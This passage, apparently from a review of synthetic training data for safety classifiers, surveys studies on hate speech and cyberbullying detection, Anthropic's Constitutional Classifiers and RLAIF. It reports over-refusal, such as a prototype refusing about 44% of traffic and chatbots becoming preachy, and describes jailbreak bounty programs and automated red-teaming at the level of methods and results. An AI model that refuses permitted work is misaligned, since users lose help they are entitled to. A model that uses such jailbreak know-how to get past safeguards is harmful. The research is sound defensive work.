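A classifier trained on real messages with human labels is 11.8 points more accurate than always giving the same answer. Replacing the human labels with Llama's lowers accuracy by 2.4 points, and replacing the messages too lowers it by another 3.3, which leaves about half of the original gain. More of the loss therefore comes from the text than from the labels, even though the synthetic set was twice as large as the real one. With equal amounts of data, the classifier trained on synthetic messages reached only 73.4% accuracy, which raises the loss from the text to 5.7 points. This split between text and labels is approximate because Llama may make different labeling mistakes on its own messages than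 on students' messages.

Llama was also the best of three generators. The classifier trained on GPT-4o's messages barely beat a baseline that always gives the same answer, and its low macro F1 suggests that it almost never flagged anything. The one trained on Grok's messages did worse than the baseline, probably because it flagged far too much. A developer could not have predicted this order from how well the models recognize bullying. When the models labeled messages directly, GPT-4o agreed with the human labels most often, at 83.1%, compared with 80.4% for Llama. Choosing the right generator therefore required some human-labeled messages, which a developer who relies entirely on synthetic data would not have.

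The study also trained BERT on smaller portions of the real data, so we can estimate how many real messages would match the synthetic set's performance. Accuracy was 73.7% with 263 real messages and 79.4% with 657. Linear interpolation between these points gives the synthetic set's accuracy of 75.8% at about 400 real messages. The synthetic set had about 2,600 messages, so it took six or seven synthetic messages to match one real one. The synthetic data compared worse on macro F1, where the 263 real messages scored 67.7, slightly above the whole synthetic set. By that measure, it took at least ten synthetic messages to match one real one.

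Generating more synthetic examples may not close the gap with real ones. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) compared synthetic and human examples on classification tasks in many languages. The two worked about equally well up to roughly 100 examples. Beyond that, human examples kept improving the classifier, while the gains from synthetic ones began to level off. At 400 examples, the gap was up to 5% for widely used languages and up to 10% for the others. These were not safety tasks, but the cyberbullying results show a similar slowdown. Increasing the number of Llama-generated messages from 100% to 120% of the size of the real set added 1.1 points, while going from 160% to 200% added only 0.5.

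*Synthetic vs. Gold* probably gave synthetic data a fairly easy test, because the generators wrote about the same four situations as the students. The students were also acting, and nobody knows how closely their messages or the generated ones resemble what children write when they really bully each other.

### Scores on synthetic tests

In the cyberbullying study, classifiers often scored above 90% on synthetic validation messages held back from training. Classifiers trained on real messages usually scored below 83% on real validation messages. The researchers suggest that the synthetic messages were less varied or expressed harm more clearly. A developer with only the synthetic messages would have seen the higher scores and expected the classifier to do far better on real messages than it could.

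Even detectors trained on human text can find synthetic text easier to classify. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) tested existing hate speech detectors on model-written text and on social media posts. The best detector overall, TweetHate, had an F1 of 0.909 on text by GPT-3.5 and 0.951 on text by the open model Vicuna, but 0.663 on human posts. Google's Perspective API scored 0.933 on GPT-3.5's text and 0.484 on human posts.

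Detectors did not score well on all synthetic text. TweetHate had an F1 of 0.746 on GPT-4's text but only 0.579 on text by OPT, an older open model. Part of this spread may reflect the share of hateful texts in each test set rather than difficulty, because F1 rises with that share. About 72% of the GPT-3.5 texts and 27% of the OPT texts were hateful, so a detector that flagged everything would score 0.84 on the first and 0.43 on the second. Becker and colleagues also seem to have tuned the detectors' thresholds on the model-written set, which would lower the scores on human posts. The drop of 0.25 or more on human posts is too large to ignore, but it probably overstates how much harder they are.

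A classifier that does well on one outside test can still do badly on another. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) examined a detector of prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text an AI system will read. The detector's developers had tuned it on examples written by GPT-4. Its average AUROC was 0.97 on a collection of single messages, but on AgentDojo, a test in which AI agents use tools to carry out tasks, it was 0.57, little better than chance. A different detector tuned on the same examples scored only 0.05 higher on AgentDojo.

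### Hate speech written in 2,285 voices

The obvious way to fill missing regions is to generate more varied examples. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *PersonaHate* by having models write in the voices of many different people. They took 305,616 posts from 4chan's politics board that Perspective had scored as likely attacks on an identity group, and had GPT-4o describe the probable author of each. They added 200,000 general descriptions of people from an existing collection, then used an algorithm to pick 2,285 personas that were as unlike each other as possible.

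Eight language models then wrote short monologues in which each persona expressed positive or negative views of 34 identity groups. A text counted as hateful if at least four of six judge models labeled it hateful. The researchers drew a balanced training set of 67,452 texts from the 791,283 usable ones, and it did not include the 4chan posts themselves.

Human annotators judged 59% of the synthetic monologues to be human-written. The monologues averaged 4.06 for naturalness on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 4.47 for real posts.

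Zhang and colleagues tested their detectors on one collection of model-written hate speech and three collections of human posts and comments. The table shows F1 scores for detectors built on RoBERTa, a small language model similar to BERT. Detoxify, LFTW and Cardiff are existing detectors trained on human-labeled data. The last column shows the average score across the three human-written collections.

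| Training data | Model-written test | Human-written tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detoxify's data | 78.1 | 69.1 |
| Detoxify's data, then PersonaHate | 87.1 | 69.8 |
| LFTW's data | 79.4 | 73.8 |
| LFTW's data, then PersonaHate | 87.8 | 73.8 |
| Cardiff's data | 82.7 | 77.1 |
| Cardiff's data, then PersonaHate | 87.1 | 76.3 |
| PersonaHate only | 87.1 | 70.4 |

On human-written posts, the detector trained only on PersonaHate beats one of the three detectors trained on human data and loses to the other two, a respectable result given that people neither wrote nor labeled any of PersonaHate. Cardiff's 6.7-point lead may be inflated because it was trained on 13 public datasets that could overlap with the test posts. DeBERTa-v3, a newer and somewhat larger model, scored 73.7 when trained only on PersonaHate, about the same as LFTW.

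The paper has weaker evidence that PersonaHate also improves existing detectors. It reports statistically significant average gains for all of them, but the averages include the model-written test, where most of the improvement occurred. On human posts, the three detectors in the table changed by +0.7, 0.0 and −0.8 points, while a BERT version of Detoxify gained about 2 points. Cardiff's F1 on one collection of tweets fell from 90.8 to 84.6, possibly because the extra training overwrote some of what it had learned from real tweets.

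Using more generators helped more than adding examples. When DeBERTa-v3 was trained on 10,000 examples about five identity groups, its average F1 on the human-written tests was 67.3 with text from one generator and 72.3 with text from eight. The full set, almost seven times as large and covering all 34 groups, added only about another point. (These averages come from the paper's table of results, which disagrees in places with its text.) A developer who has been relying on one generator can therefore improve a classifier by using several, without producing more examples.

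Synthetic data helped most with topics that the human data had missed. The researchers generated just 540 examples on the six topics in a benchmark of hate that emerged around recent events, such as disputes over masks and vaccines. Further training on these examples raised Cardiff's F1 on the benchmark from 61.1 to 72.7 and LFTW's from 63.2 to 69.9. However, someone had already identified the missing topics, and the generators could not have revealed a new form of abuse that nobody had described.

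### Repetitive insults

Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, studied detoxification, in which a model rewrites a toxic sentence politely while keeping its meaning. Training such a model requires pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. The researchers took the neutral sentences from human-made pairs and had five open models, altered internally so that they would not refuse, write toxic versions. They then trained the same rewriting model on each set of pairs and tested it on toxic sentences written by people.

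The rewriter trained on human pairs scored 0.481 on a joint measure of politeness, preserved meaning and fluency, and those trained on synthetic pairs scored between 0.428 and 0.459. When the synthetic pairs instead used model-written toxic versions of negative film reviews, the scores fell to between 0.322 and 0.362. Much of this further drop was in preserved meaning. Film reviews are also a different kind of text from the test sentences, so the training set probably didn't cover some of what was in the test.

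Pletenev and colleagues attribute the performance losses to the synthetic data's narrow vocabulary. The human data contained 390 distinct insults, while the ten synthetic sets each contained between 293 and 386. The synthetic sets also repeated a few words more often. One model used a single swear word 15,413 times, while the most common swear word in the human data appeared 6,080 times.

The number of distinct insults can't be the whole explanation, though. The best synthetic set had only 310, while one of the film review sets had 386 and scored just 0.338. Among the five sets made from the same neutral sentences, the number of distinct insults has almost no correlation with the joint score. How evenly a model uses its insults, or whether it puts them where a person would, may matter more than how many different ones it uses.

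These results are about rewriting. A narrow vocabulary may harm classification less, because a rewriter has to find and replace every insult in a sentence, while a classifier can flag the whole message after detecting one. The classifier loses this advantage when the hostility is indirect and the message contains no insults.

Non-toxic synthetic text also has a limited vocabulary, even when large models generate it. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compared human and synthetic training data for chatbots and found more varied wording in the human data, with no significant difference in variety between small, medium and large generators. New words also kept appearing much faster in the human text as the datasets grew, which may help explain why adding synthetic training data stops helping sooner than adding human data. Deshpande and colleagues found that steering a generator toward a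 concept reduces variety further.

Newer models will not necessarily solve the problem. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compared four ChatGPT models with 240 human writers and found that the two newest, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, differed most from people. GPT-4.5 differed partly because its vocabulary was more varied than the older models'. A generator can therefore use a wide range of words and still not write like the people whose content a classifier has to detect.

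### Adding synthetic text to real text

The most favorable results come from *ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026), which kept some real examples in the training set. The study replaced half of the training data from four collections of hateful posts with synthetic toxic text, then compared the results with those from the full set of real examples.

The generator is a generative adversarial network, in which one model writes text and another learns to distinguish it from real posts. The writing models are small and are first trained on real toxic posts from each category. Training then alternates between making their text less like neutral sentences, which a large language model supplies, and making it harder to distinguish from real posts. The large language model never has to write anything toxic, so its refusals don't matter.

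| Training data | Macro F1 with BERT | Macro F1 with RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half of the real data | 53.2 | 55.2 |
| Half, plus copies of real toxic posts | 53.6 | 55.6 |
| Half, plus posts translated to German and back | 54.7 | 56.3 |
| Half, plus text from GPT-4.1 nano | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| Half, plus ToxiGAN text | 55.2 | 57.3 |
| All of the real data | 54.8 | 57.6 |

ToxiGAN did slightly better than gold with BERT and slightly worse with RoBERTa. Across both classifiers and two measures, it matched or beat gold in all eight comparisons on two of the four collections, one of tweets and one of gaming chats, and did worse in all eight on the other two.

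Matching the gold data was not very hard in this experiment, because adding the second half of the real data improved macro F1 by only 1.6 points with BERT and 2.4 with RoBERTa. With BERT, translating the posts into German and back improved the score almost as much. The result shows that synthetic text can supplement a real dataset that already covers most of what the classifier needs. Li and colleagues did not test whether ToxiGAN's text could replace that dataset.

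This difference between adding and replacing explains much of the disagreement between studies. When synthetic text replaces all the real text, any kind of abuse the generator leaves out is missing from the training set. When half of the real text stays, it still covers most kinds of abuse, and the synthetic text can correct their proportions or supply a topic that was absent. (How small the real share can be is a separate question.)

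Adding synthetic text can still make a classifier worse. Both classifiers performed worse with the GPT-4.1 nano text than with no extra text, and Li and colleagues suspect that the model's safety training had made the text milder. OpenAI's moderation classifier also got worse when developers added synthetic examples with unreliable labels.

### Rewriting real posts

Synthetic text also varies in how much of it comes from real content. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (2024), a survey of work on misinformation, distinguishes between rewriting existing examples and generating new ones from scratch. Rewriting changes the wording but keeps the meaning. If a developer rewrites a representative sample of real posts, the new set should have roughly the same mix of targets and topics, provided the model doesn't soften the posts.

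In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested how closely rewritten posts match their originals. They used uncensored models to rewrite 200 posts from 4chan that OpenAI's moderation model had flagged as harmful. The moderation model still flagged 184 of the rewrites. The researchers then gave both versions of each post to nine chat models as part of nine harmless tasks, such as translation and summarizing, and counted how many tasks led to a harmful response.

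Results did not differ significantly between the real and rewritten posts. GPT-5.2, for example, gave harmful responses in an average of 3.27 tasks per real post and 3.20 per rewritten one. The largest difference among the nine models was 0.10.

The study by Chu and colleagues is good evidence that rewritten posts can stand in for real ones when testing how chatbots respond to them. It is only indirect evidence about training, because they did not train any classifiers on the posts. They also dropped the 16 posts that rewriting had changed the most, those that no longer registered as harmful.

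Pletenev and colleagues also had models rewrite real sentences, but those sentences were neutral, so the models had to invent the toxic content. Chu and colleagues started with real abusive text. That difference probably matters more than whether a method counts as rewriting, because models have trouble inventing the range of ways people are abusive.

If all the harmful examples are synthetic and all the harmless ones are real, a classifier can separate them by recognizing the generating model's writing style. The fact-checking survey warns of this problem in detectors for claims worth checking. Deshpande and colleagues' steering experiments were vulnerable to the same problem because they paired synthetic harmful text with real harmless text. Developers can avoid it by using the same models to write both harmful and harmless examples, as the cyberbullying and PersonaHate researchers did,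 or by rewriting the harmless examples as well.

Rewriting requires real harmful posts, so it helps little with categories where almost none exist. However, it doesn't necessarily require anyone to read them. Chu and colleagues used a moderation model to select their posts and check the rewritten versions, and Zhang and colleagues used Perspective scores to select the posts behind their personas. Abuse that such software fails to flag never reaches the model that does the rewriting, so the synthetic data misses it too.

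## Classifiers trained from written rules

There are few real examples of chemical weapons content to rewrite, so Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, started from written rules. It wrote a constitution, a list of what is and isn't allowed, and had models turn the rules into training examples. The classifiers trained on these examples, called Constitutional Classifiers, are the largest published test of synthetic data in safety training.

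The classifiers have to stop people who try to get past them using jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Anthropic was mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, strategies that work on nearly every question in a subject, because making a weapon takes many steps and an amateur would need detailed, correct help with most of them.

### From rules to training data

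Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one classifier to read users' prompts and another to read the chatbot's answers. They built the training set in six steps:

1. They write two lists of rules. The harmful list for chemical weapons covers acquiring, producing and delivering the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. The harmless list includes household chemicals and school chemistry. It also includes unrelated crimes such as counterfeiting, because this classifier should react only to chemical weapons.
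2. A helpful-only model writes queries for every category on both lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Another model finds and removes refusals, which even a helpful-only model sometimes produces.
4. Models and software translate, paraphrase and otherwise transform the examples. The meaning stays the same, so the label does too.
5. A helpful-only model invents new attacks, a form of automated red-teaming.
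6. The researchers add a pool of ordinary harmless conversations and fine-tune the classifiers on everything.

Many of the attacks in the fifth step got past the target model but produced text that didn't answer the harmful question, and training on those made the classifiers worse. The researchers therefore kept an attack only if the answer overlapped enough with a helpful-only model's answer. They balanced the attacks with harmless questions about the same subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. The attacks and harmless questions together made up less than 2% of the training data, and one of the two main systems was trained without either.

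Each text gets its label from the rules used to generate it, a method that had failed for OpenAI's moderation classifier. Anthropic got a better result, possibly because its generator rarely refused and a model removed the remaining refusals, but Sharma and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Stopping an answer partway through

A chatbot shows its answer as it writes, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The output classifier therefore has to score the unfinished answer after every token and stop the answer once the score passes a threshold. But the training labels apply only to whole answers.

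Let *y* be the label of an answer with *T* tokens, and let *pₜ* be the classifier's estimate, after *t* tokens, of the probability that the whole answer is harmful. Training minimizes

loss = λ × (next-token loss) + Σ BCE(*y*, *pₜ*), summed over *t* = 1, …, *T*

BCE is binary cross-entropy, which is −ln *pₜ* for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − *pₜ*) for a harmless one. A confident mistake therefore produces a large loss. The next-token loss also trains the classifier on ordinary text prediction, which discourages overfitting, and λ sets the weight of this loss.

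The simplest choice for *pₜ* is the score *sₜ* that the classifier gives at the current token. In use, however, a later low score can't undo an earlier high one, because the answer has already stopped. The highest score so far reflects this better. Suppose an answer has three tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. The running maximum is then 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, and the cross-entropy terms add up as follows:

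| True label | Using the current score | Using the running maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Harmless | 2.6 | 4.7 |

With the running maximum, the classifier pays less for relaxing after it has caught a harmful answer, and more for a single false alarm in a harmless one. The drawback is that training then adjusts only the highest-scoring token, which can make it unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore move gradually from one to the other:

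*pₜ* = (1 − ω) *sₜ* + ω max(*s*₁, …, *sₜ*)

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

To see whether the classifier stops answers early enough, the researchers cut off 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts at the point where the system would have stopped them. A judge model flagged 117 of the blocked answers, about 1.2% of the attempts, as already containing harmful information.

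### Removing the harmless rules

One experiment removed all the examples generated from the harmless list but kept the fixed pool of ordinary conversations. Robustness, the share of attacks blocked, was over 40% higher with the generated harmless examples than without them.

Harmless examples probably help a classifier catch attacks because they let developers set a lower threshold for blocking. Developers choose the threshold so that the classifier blocks no more than a fixed share of harmless conversations. A classifier trained without harmless questions about toxic chemicals will give many of them high scores, so developers have to raise the threshold, and the classifier misses more attacks. Training on ordinary conversations doesn't solve this problem because few of them are close to the boundary between harmless and harmful.

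The harmless list has three parts: harmless chemistry, harmless questions about other subjects, and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry. Leaving out any one part made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier. In early experiments, the researchers also reduced false positives by finding subjects the classifier blocked too often, adding them to the list and retraining.

### The 2025 tests

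Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and an estimated 183 actively took part. From usage logs, Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours, which is why the paper's headline figure is over 3,000 hours. The testers had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. An answer counted if a judge model rated it as having at least half as much relevant detail as a typical answer from a helpful-only model.

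None of the 113 reports met that standard on all ten questions. When the researchers required about as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no single report contained answers to more than five questions. The most successful tester had answers to six across all of their reports combined.

The software developer Simon Willison objected that a jailbreak would reveal a worrying gap even if it worked on only some of the questions. By that standard the testers did find gaps, since nine reports each contained answers to more than six questions at half detail. Sharma and colleagues respond that many high-scoring answers were long and general, and would have been much less useful than their scores suggest.

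A more serious problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which is too much for a commercial product. Refusing that much makes it easier to block attacks, so the bounty result is weak evidence of how well a usable version would hold up.

The paper's other main results come from a different system, which covered only chemical weapons and used smaller classifiers. Claude refused over 95% of automatically assembled jailbreak attempts with these classifiers and 14% without them. The 5,681 test attempts used techniques absent from the training data. But they all concerned the same ten questions, and the researchers had chosen the thresholds that worked best on their jailbreak dataset, so the 95% figure may be slightly optimistic.

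The classifiers raised the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Chemistry questions were affected more. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry questions, on top of the 3.6% that Claude already refused. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, they blocked 26% of the harmless chemistry questions. Larger classifiers did better on these questions, which suggests that the smaller ones lacked the chemistry knowledge to tell harmless questions from harmful ones.

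The bounty program's 3,000 hours of human attacks targeted the prototype, not the system that increased refusals by 0.38 points. The researchers did replay a sample of those attacks against an improved version of the prototype that refused about 1.7% of production traffic. It blocked more of them than the prototype had, but the testers had designed the attacks for the prototype, and someone attacking the new version would adapt.

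### The 2026 version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) supply much of the missing evidence in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They rebuilt the 2025 design with thresholds suitable for real use, so that it refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and had people attack it. Testers found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight target questions at half detail, after a self-reported average of 27 hours each. The two programs used different questions and tested different models, but the much lower refusal rate probably explains a good part of the change.

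Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, gives another count of one universal jailbreak found against the first version in a bounty program. This count probably refers to a public challenge rather than the program with 405 invited testers. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic opened a demo to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025.

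The new design uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it, instead of reading the prompt and answer separately. This was more robust but took 50% more compute to run. The next version had two stages. A lightweight classifier read everything and passed about a tenth of the traffic to a better one. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes almost no extra compute because it reads the hidden states Claude has already calculated while writing its answer.

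The probe also uses a different streaming loss. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless sentence, but only one of them turns harmful later. The 2025 loss, at least early in training, pushes the score for that shared sentence toward 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful. The new loss weights each position *t* by

*wₜ* = exp(*zₜ*/τ) / Σ exp(*zₖ*/τ), summed over all positions *k*

Here *zₜ* is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't trigger a block. The constant τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. With τ = 1, a position with a score of 3 gets about 1,100 times the weight of one with a score of −4. Training therefore barely penalizes the probe for treating the harmless opening as harmless, but still heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless answer.

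The next table compares the four systems. A high-risk jailbreak is one that answers more than five of the eight questions at half detail.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused | Running cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150% |
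| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a jailbreak that answered all eight questions, even at half detail. But the jailbreak rates are based on very few successes. At the rebuilt 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the rewards and four of the questions partway through. The reduction in computation is much better established than the improvement in robustness between the last three versions.

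A bounty program can miss universal jailbreaks. In the program for the two-stage version, no single jailbreak got the model to answer all the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But experts working outside the program did find universal jailbreaks against that version, using substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote in the paper. The clean result for the final version is therefore weak evidence that a skilled, well-equipped attacker would fail.

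The 0.05% figure comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on December 1, 2025. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries and reports an 87% drop from the earlier 0.38%. But the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, which would include any that really were about weapons. The 2025 design also refused only 0.073% of queries when the same researchers rebuilt it, so the new architecture accounts for a drop of about a third at most. Even so, refusing about one query in 2,000 is acceptable for a company.

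### What people contributed

Models wrote nearly all the harmful training examples, but people helped produce most of the other data. Contractors supplied the pool of harmless conversations for the 2025 classifiers. Both teams set thresholds using WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The second team generally allowed its classifiers to refuse 0.1% of these conversations. It also compared probe designs on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to get weapons information.

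People also did the decisive testing. The 2025 classifiers blocked 95% of automated attacks, but further adversarial testing exposed the weaknesses that led to the exchange classifier. In the first bounty program, one apparent universal jailbreak actually exploited a software bug that kept sending text after the classifier had flagged it. Testing the classifier alone would not have caught this bug. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that developers need regular human red-teaming as well as synthetic tests, because those who rely only on synthetic tests can overfit to a limited set of cases.

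Unlike the cyberbullying study, neither paper compares its classifiers with ones trained on human-labeled examples, so we don't know whether using synthetic data reduced the performance of Anthropic's classifiers, or by how much. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to production traffic could improve the classifiers, so the current training data probably still differs somewhat from that traffic.

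### Small classifiers for company policies

Two smaller studies from 2026 did use human labels to test classifiers trained from a written policy. Their policies are mostly business rules, such as keeping a bank's chatbot on topic.

In *BARRED*, Mazza and Levi (2026) started with a description of the policy and 10 to 30 unlabeled examples. GPT-5 mini listed how cases could vary, then wrote difficult cases to fit a chosen label. To check each label, one copy of the model defended it, right or wrong, to two other copies acting as judges. If the judges didn't both accept the label within two rounds, the model revised the case using their objections or eventually dropped it. The researchers fine-tuned small models on 1,000 of these examples per policy.

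The table shows accuracy on human-labeled tests, except in the last column. There the test cases were synthetic, and a person had verified them.

| Policy | Human-labeled cases | GPT-4.1 nano, untrained | GPT-4.1 nano, trained | GPT-5 mini, untrained | Trained nano on synthetic test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redirect users who repeat themselves | 158 | 52% | 96% | 94% | 93% |
| Never reveal employees' locations | 112 | 70% | 87% | 87% | 98% |
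| Follow instructions when planning | 164 | 52% | 93% | 92% | 98% |
| Detect health advice | 200 | 80% | 89% | 73% | 99% |

Training greatly improved the small model on every policy. It then scored about the same as GPT-5 mini, which had written its training data, on three policies and much higher on health advice. (A two-point lead on 158 cases is only about three cases.) On three policies, scores were again higher on the synthetic test than on the human-labeled one, by up to 11 points.

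The debate accounted for much of the difference. In a separate comparison, accuracy on human-labeled cases fell from 85% to 58% when the researchers trained on unchecked examples, and to 53% when a single model checked and revised its own work. Difficult cases are easy to mislabel, which may be why checking matters so much here.

*Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) trained classifiers for two financial applications at JPMorgan Chase. The harmless queries came from real users, and a model wrote the violations. A second model saw a real query next to a generated one, guessed which was fake and explained why. A third used these explanations to improve the first model's instructions. This should make it harder for the classifier to succeed by recognizing a model's writing style.

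The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a model small enough to run cheaply on every message, and tested it on real queries that people had labeled.

| Task | Test queries | Always "safe," accuracy | Fence, accuracy | Fence, macro F1 | GPT-5.2, macro F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | 581 | 80% | 95% | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Off-topic questions | 200 | 77% | 76% | 0.66 | 0.45 |

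The classifier for prompt injections, which had 500 real and 500 generated training examples, worked well. The off-topic classifier had half as many, and was slightly less accurate than one that calls every query safe. Its macro F1 shows that it caught some off-topic questions, but it also raised about as many false alarms. One possible reason is that users can go off topic in many ways, and a few hundred generated examples cover few of them. Feedback from the second model helped. Without it, using examples from a single pass through the generator, macro F1 was lower, at 0.86 for prompt injections and 0.45 for off-topic questions.

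### Disturbing content and contested speech

None of these studies tested the method on disturbing content, and none generated images. Anthropic's classifiers detect hazardous information, and sparing labelers is not the main benefit of synthetic data for that task. If the same pipeline worked for graphic violence, it could spare people a lot of reading, because models write the examples and remove the flawed ones.

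The closest attempt at broader coverage is *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open classifier inspired by Anthropic's method. Its constitution has 46 policies and 2,940 subcategories, on subjects such as self-harm and extremism as well as weapons. For each harmful subcategory, the developers generated harmless prompts that keep the topic and vocabulary but change the intent. The smaller of its two versions averaged an F1 score of 90.9 out of 100 across seven public benchmarks, higher than every open classifier it was compared with, including some that were 30 times larger.

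This is encouraging for disturbing text, but *HaloGuard 1.0* reads only users' prompts, and a request for a graphic story is usually much milder than the story. It also missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. Its developers attribute most of the apparent misses to wrong labels in the benchmarks. If they are right, other classifiers' scores on those benchmarks are unreliable too.

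The rules for contested speech are themselves in dispute. An international treaty lists the chemicals in Anthropic's rules, and a chemist can say whether a text explains how to make one, but no such list exists for harassment. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes how the technology company Cisco wrote its rules, which run to more than 300 lines for harassment alone. Cisco already had a public definition, a workbook for labelers and a prompt for its software, but these contradicted each other on questions such as whether criticizing a public figure's job performance counts as harassment. People had to debate and resolve each contradiction.

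Labelers still disagreed when they had long rules to follow. Cisco's annotators read the full rules and labeled 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. In 30% of the conversations, three annotators did not all agree on whether the user intended a nonviolent crime. They disagreed about harassment in only 4%, though this may be because few of the requests came close to harassment.

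A developer could use a generator to turn Cisco's rules into as many examples as it wanted, and a classifier trained on them might learn the rules well. But another company could make the opposite decision about criticism of public figures, and a classifier trained on that company's rules could score just as highly on that company's test.

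## AI judgments in place of human ratings

Constitutional Classifiers are separate from the chatbot and block harmful text. Developers also train the chatbot itself to answer better, which used to require people to read pairs of answers and choose between them. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge model makes the choice. People read much less as a result, although the best-known experiments started from material that people had already read.

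### What the raters did

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the feedback. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two possible answers at every turn. Those working on helpfulness picked the better answer. Those working on harmlessness tried to provoke the model into using toxic language or helping with something like a bank robbery, then picked the more harmful answer. The conversation continued from that answer, so raters who succeeded in provoking the model read increasingly harmful material.

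Anthropic warned these raters about upsetting content and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task. They produced about 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. At one point, roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of all the data from the main crowdwork platform, so a small group may have read much of the harmful content.

A preference model then learns to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*), and training minimizes the average of

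loss = −ln σ(*r*(*x*, *y₊*) − *r*(*x*, *y₋*))

where *y₊* is the better answer and *y₋* the worse one. The function σ(*d*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵈ) converts a difference in scores into the probability that a rater would prefer the first answer. If the better answer scores 2 points higher, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

In the last step, the chatbot answers many prompts, the preference model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point. Even in RLHF, then, the rewards come from a model trained on human labels. RLAIF replaces those labels with AI judgments.

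### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic replaced human harmlessness labels with a model's judgments, guided by 16 written principles. Under one of them, the model picks the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

The first stage is self-critique. A helpful-only model answers a hostile prompt, criticizes its own answer according to a randomly chosen principle, and rewrites it. In the paper's example, a user wants to hack into a neighbor's wifi. The model first recommends an app, then criticizes this as an invasion of privacy, then advises against the idea. The researchers repeated the cycle four times per prompt and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate, and large models did about as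 well when they rewrote the answer without a critique.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model generates two answers to each hostile prompt. A judge model receives both answers and one of the principles, then answers a multiple-choice question about which is better. The probability it gives each option becomes the label, so an answer given 70% gets a label of 0.7 instead of 1. The researchers trained a preference model on these labels and ran reinforcement learning as before.

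*Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* also tested having the judge reason step by step before choosing. This improved its judgment but pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 1, and chatbots trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6 worked better, probably because it stopped the preference model from learning huge rewards for small improvements. For a label *p*, the model's loss is lowest when its scores for the two responses differ by ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 4.6 for a label of 0.99 but only 0.4 for a label of 0.6. Even with the limit, chatbots that trained for too long became preachy, or told people who sent hostile prompts "you are valid, valued, and cared for."

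The abstract says that the method uses no human labels identifying harmful outputs. That is true of the training labels, but people still contributed a lot:

| Material | From people | From models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile prompts used in both stages | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Extra hostile prompts for reinforcement learning | 0 | 491,142 |
| Harmlessness comparisons for training | 0 | 182,831 |
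| Helpfulness comparisons for training | 135,296 | 0 |
| Harmlessness comparisons in the final tests | 8,135 | 0 |

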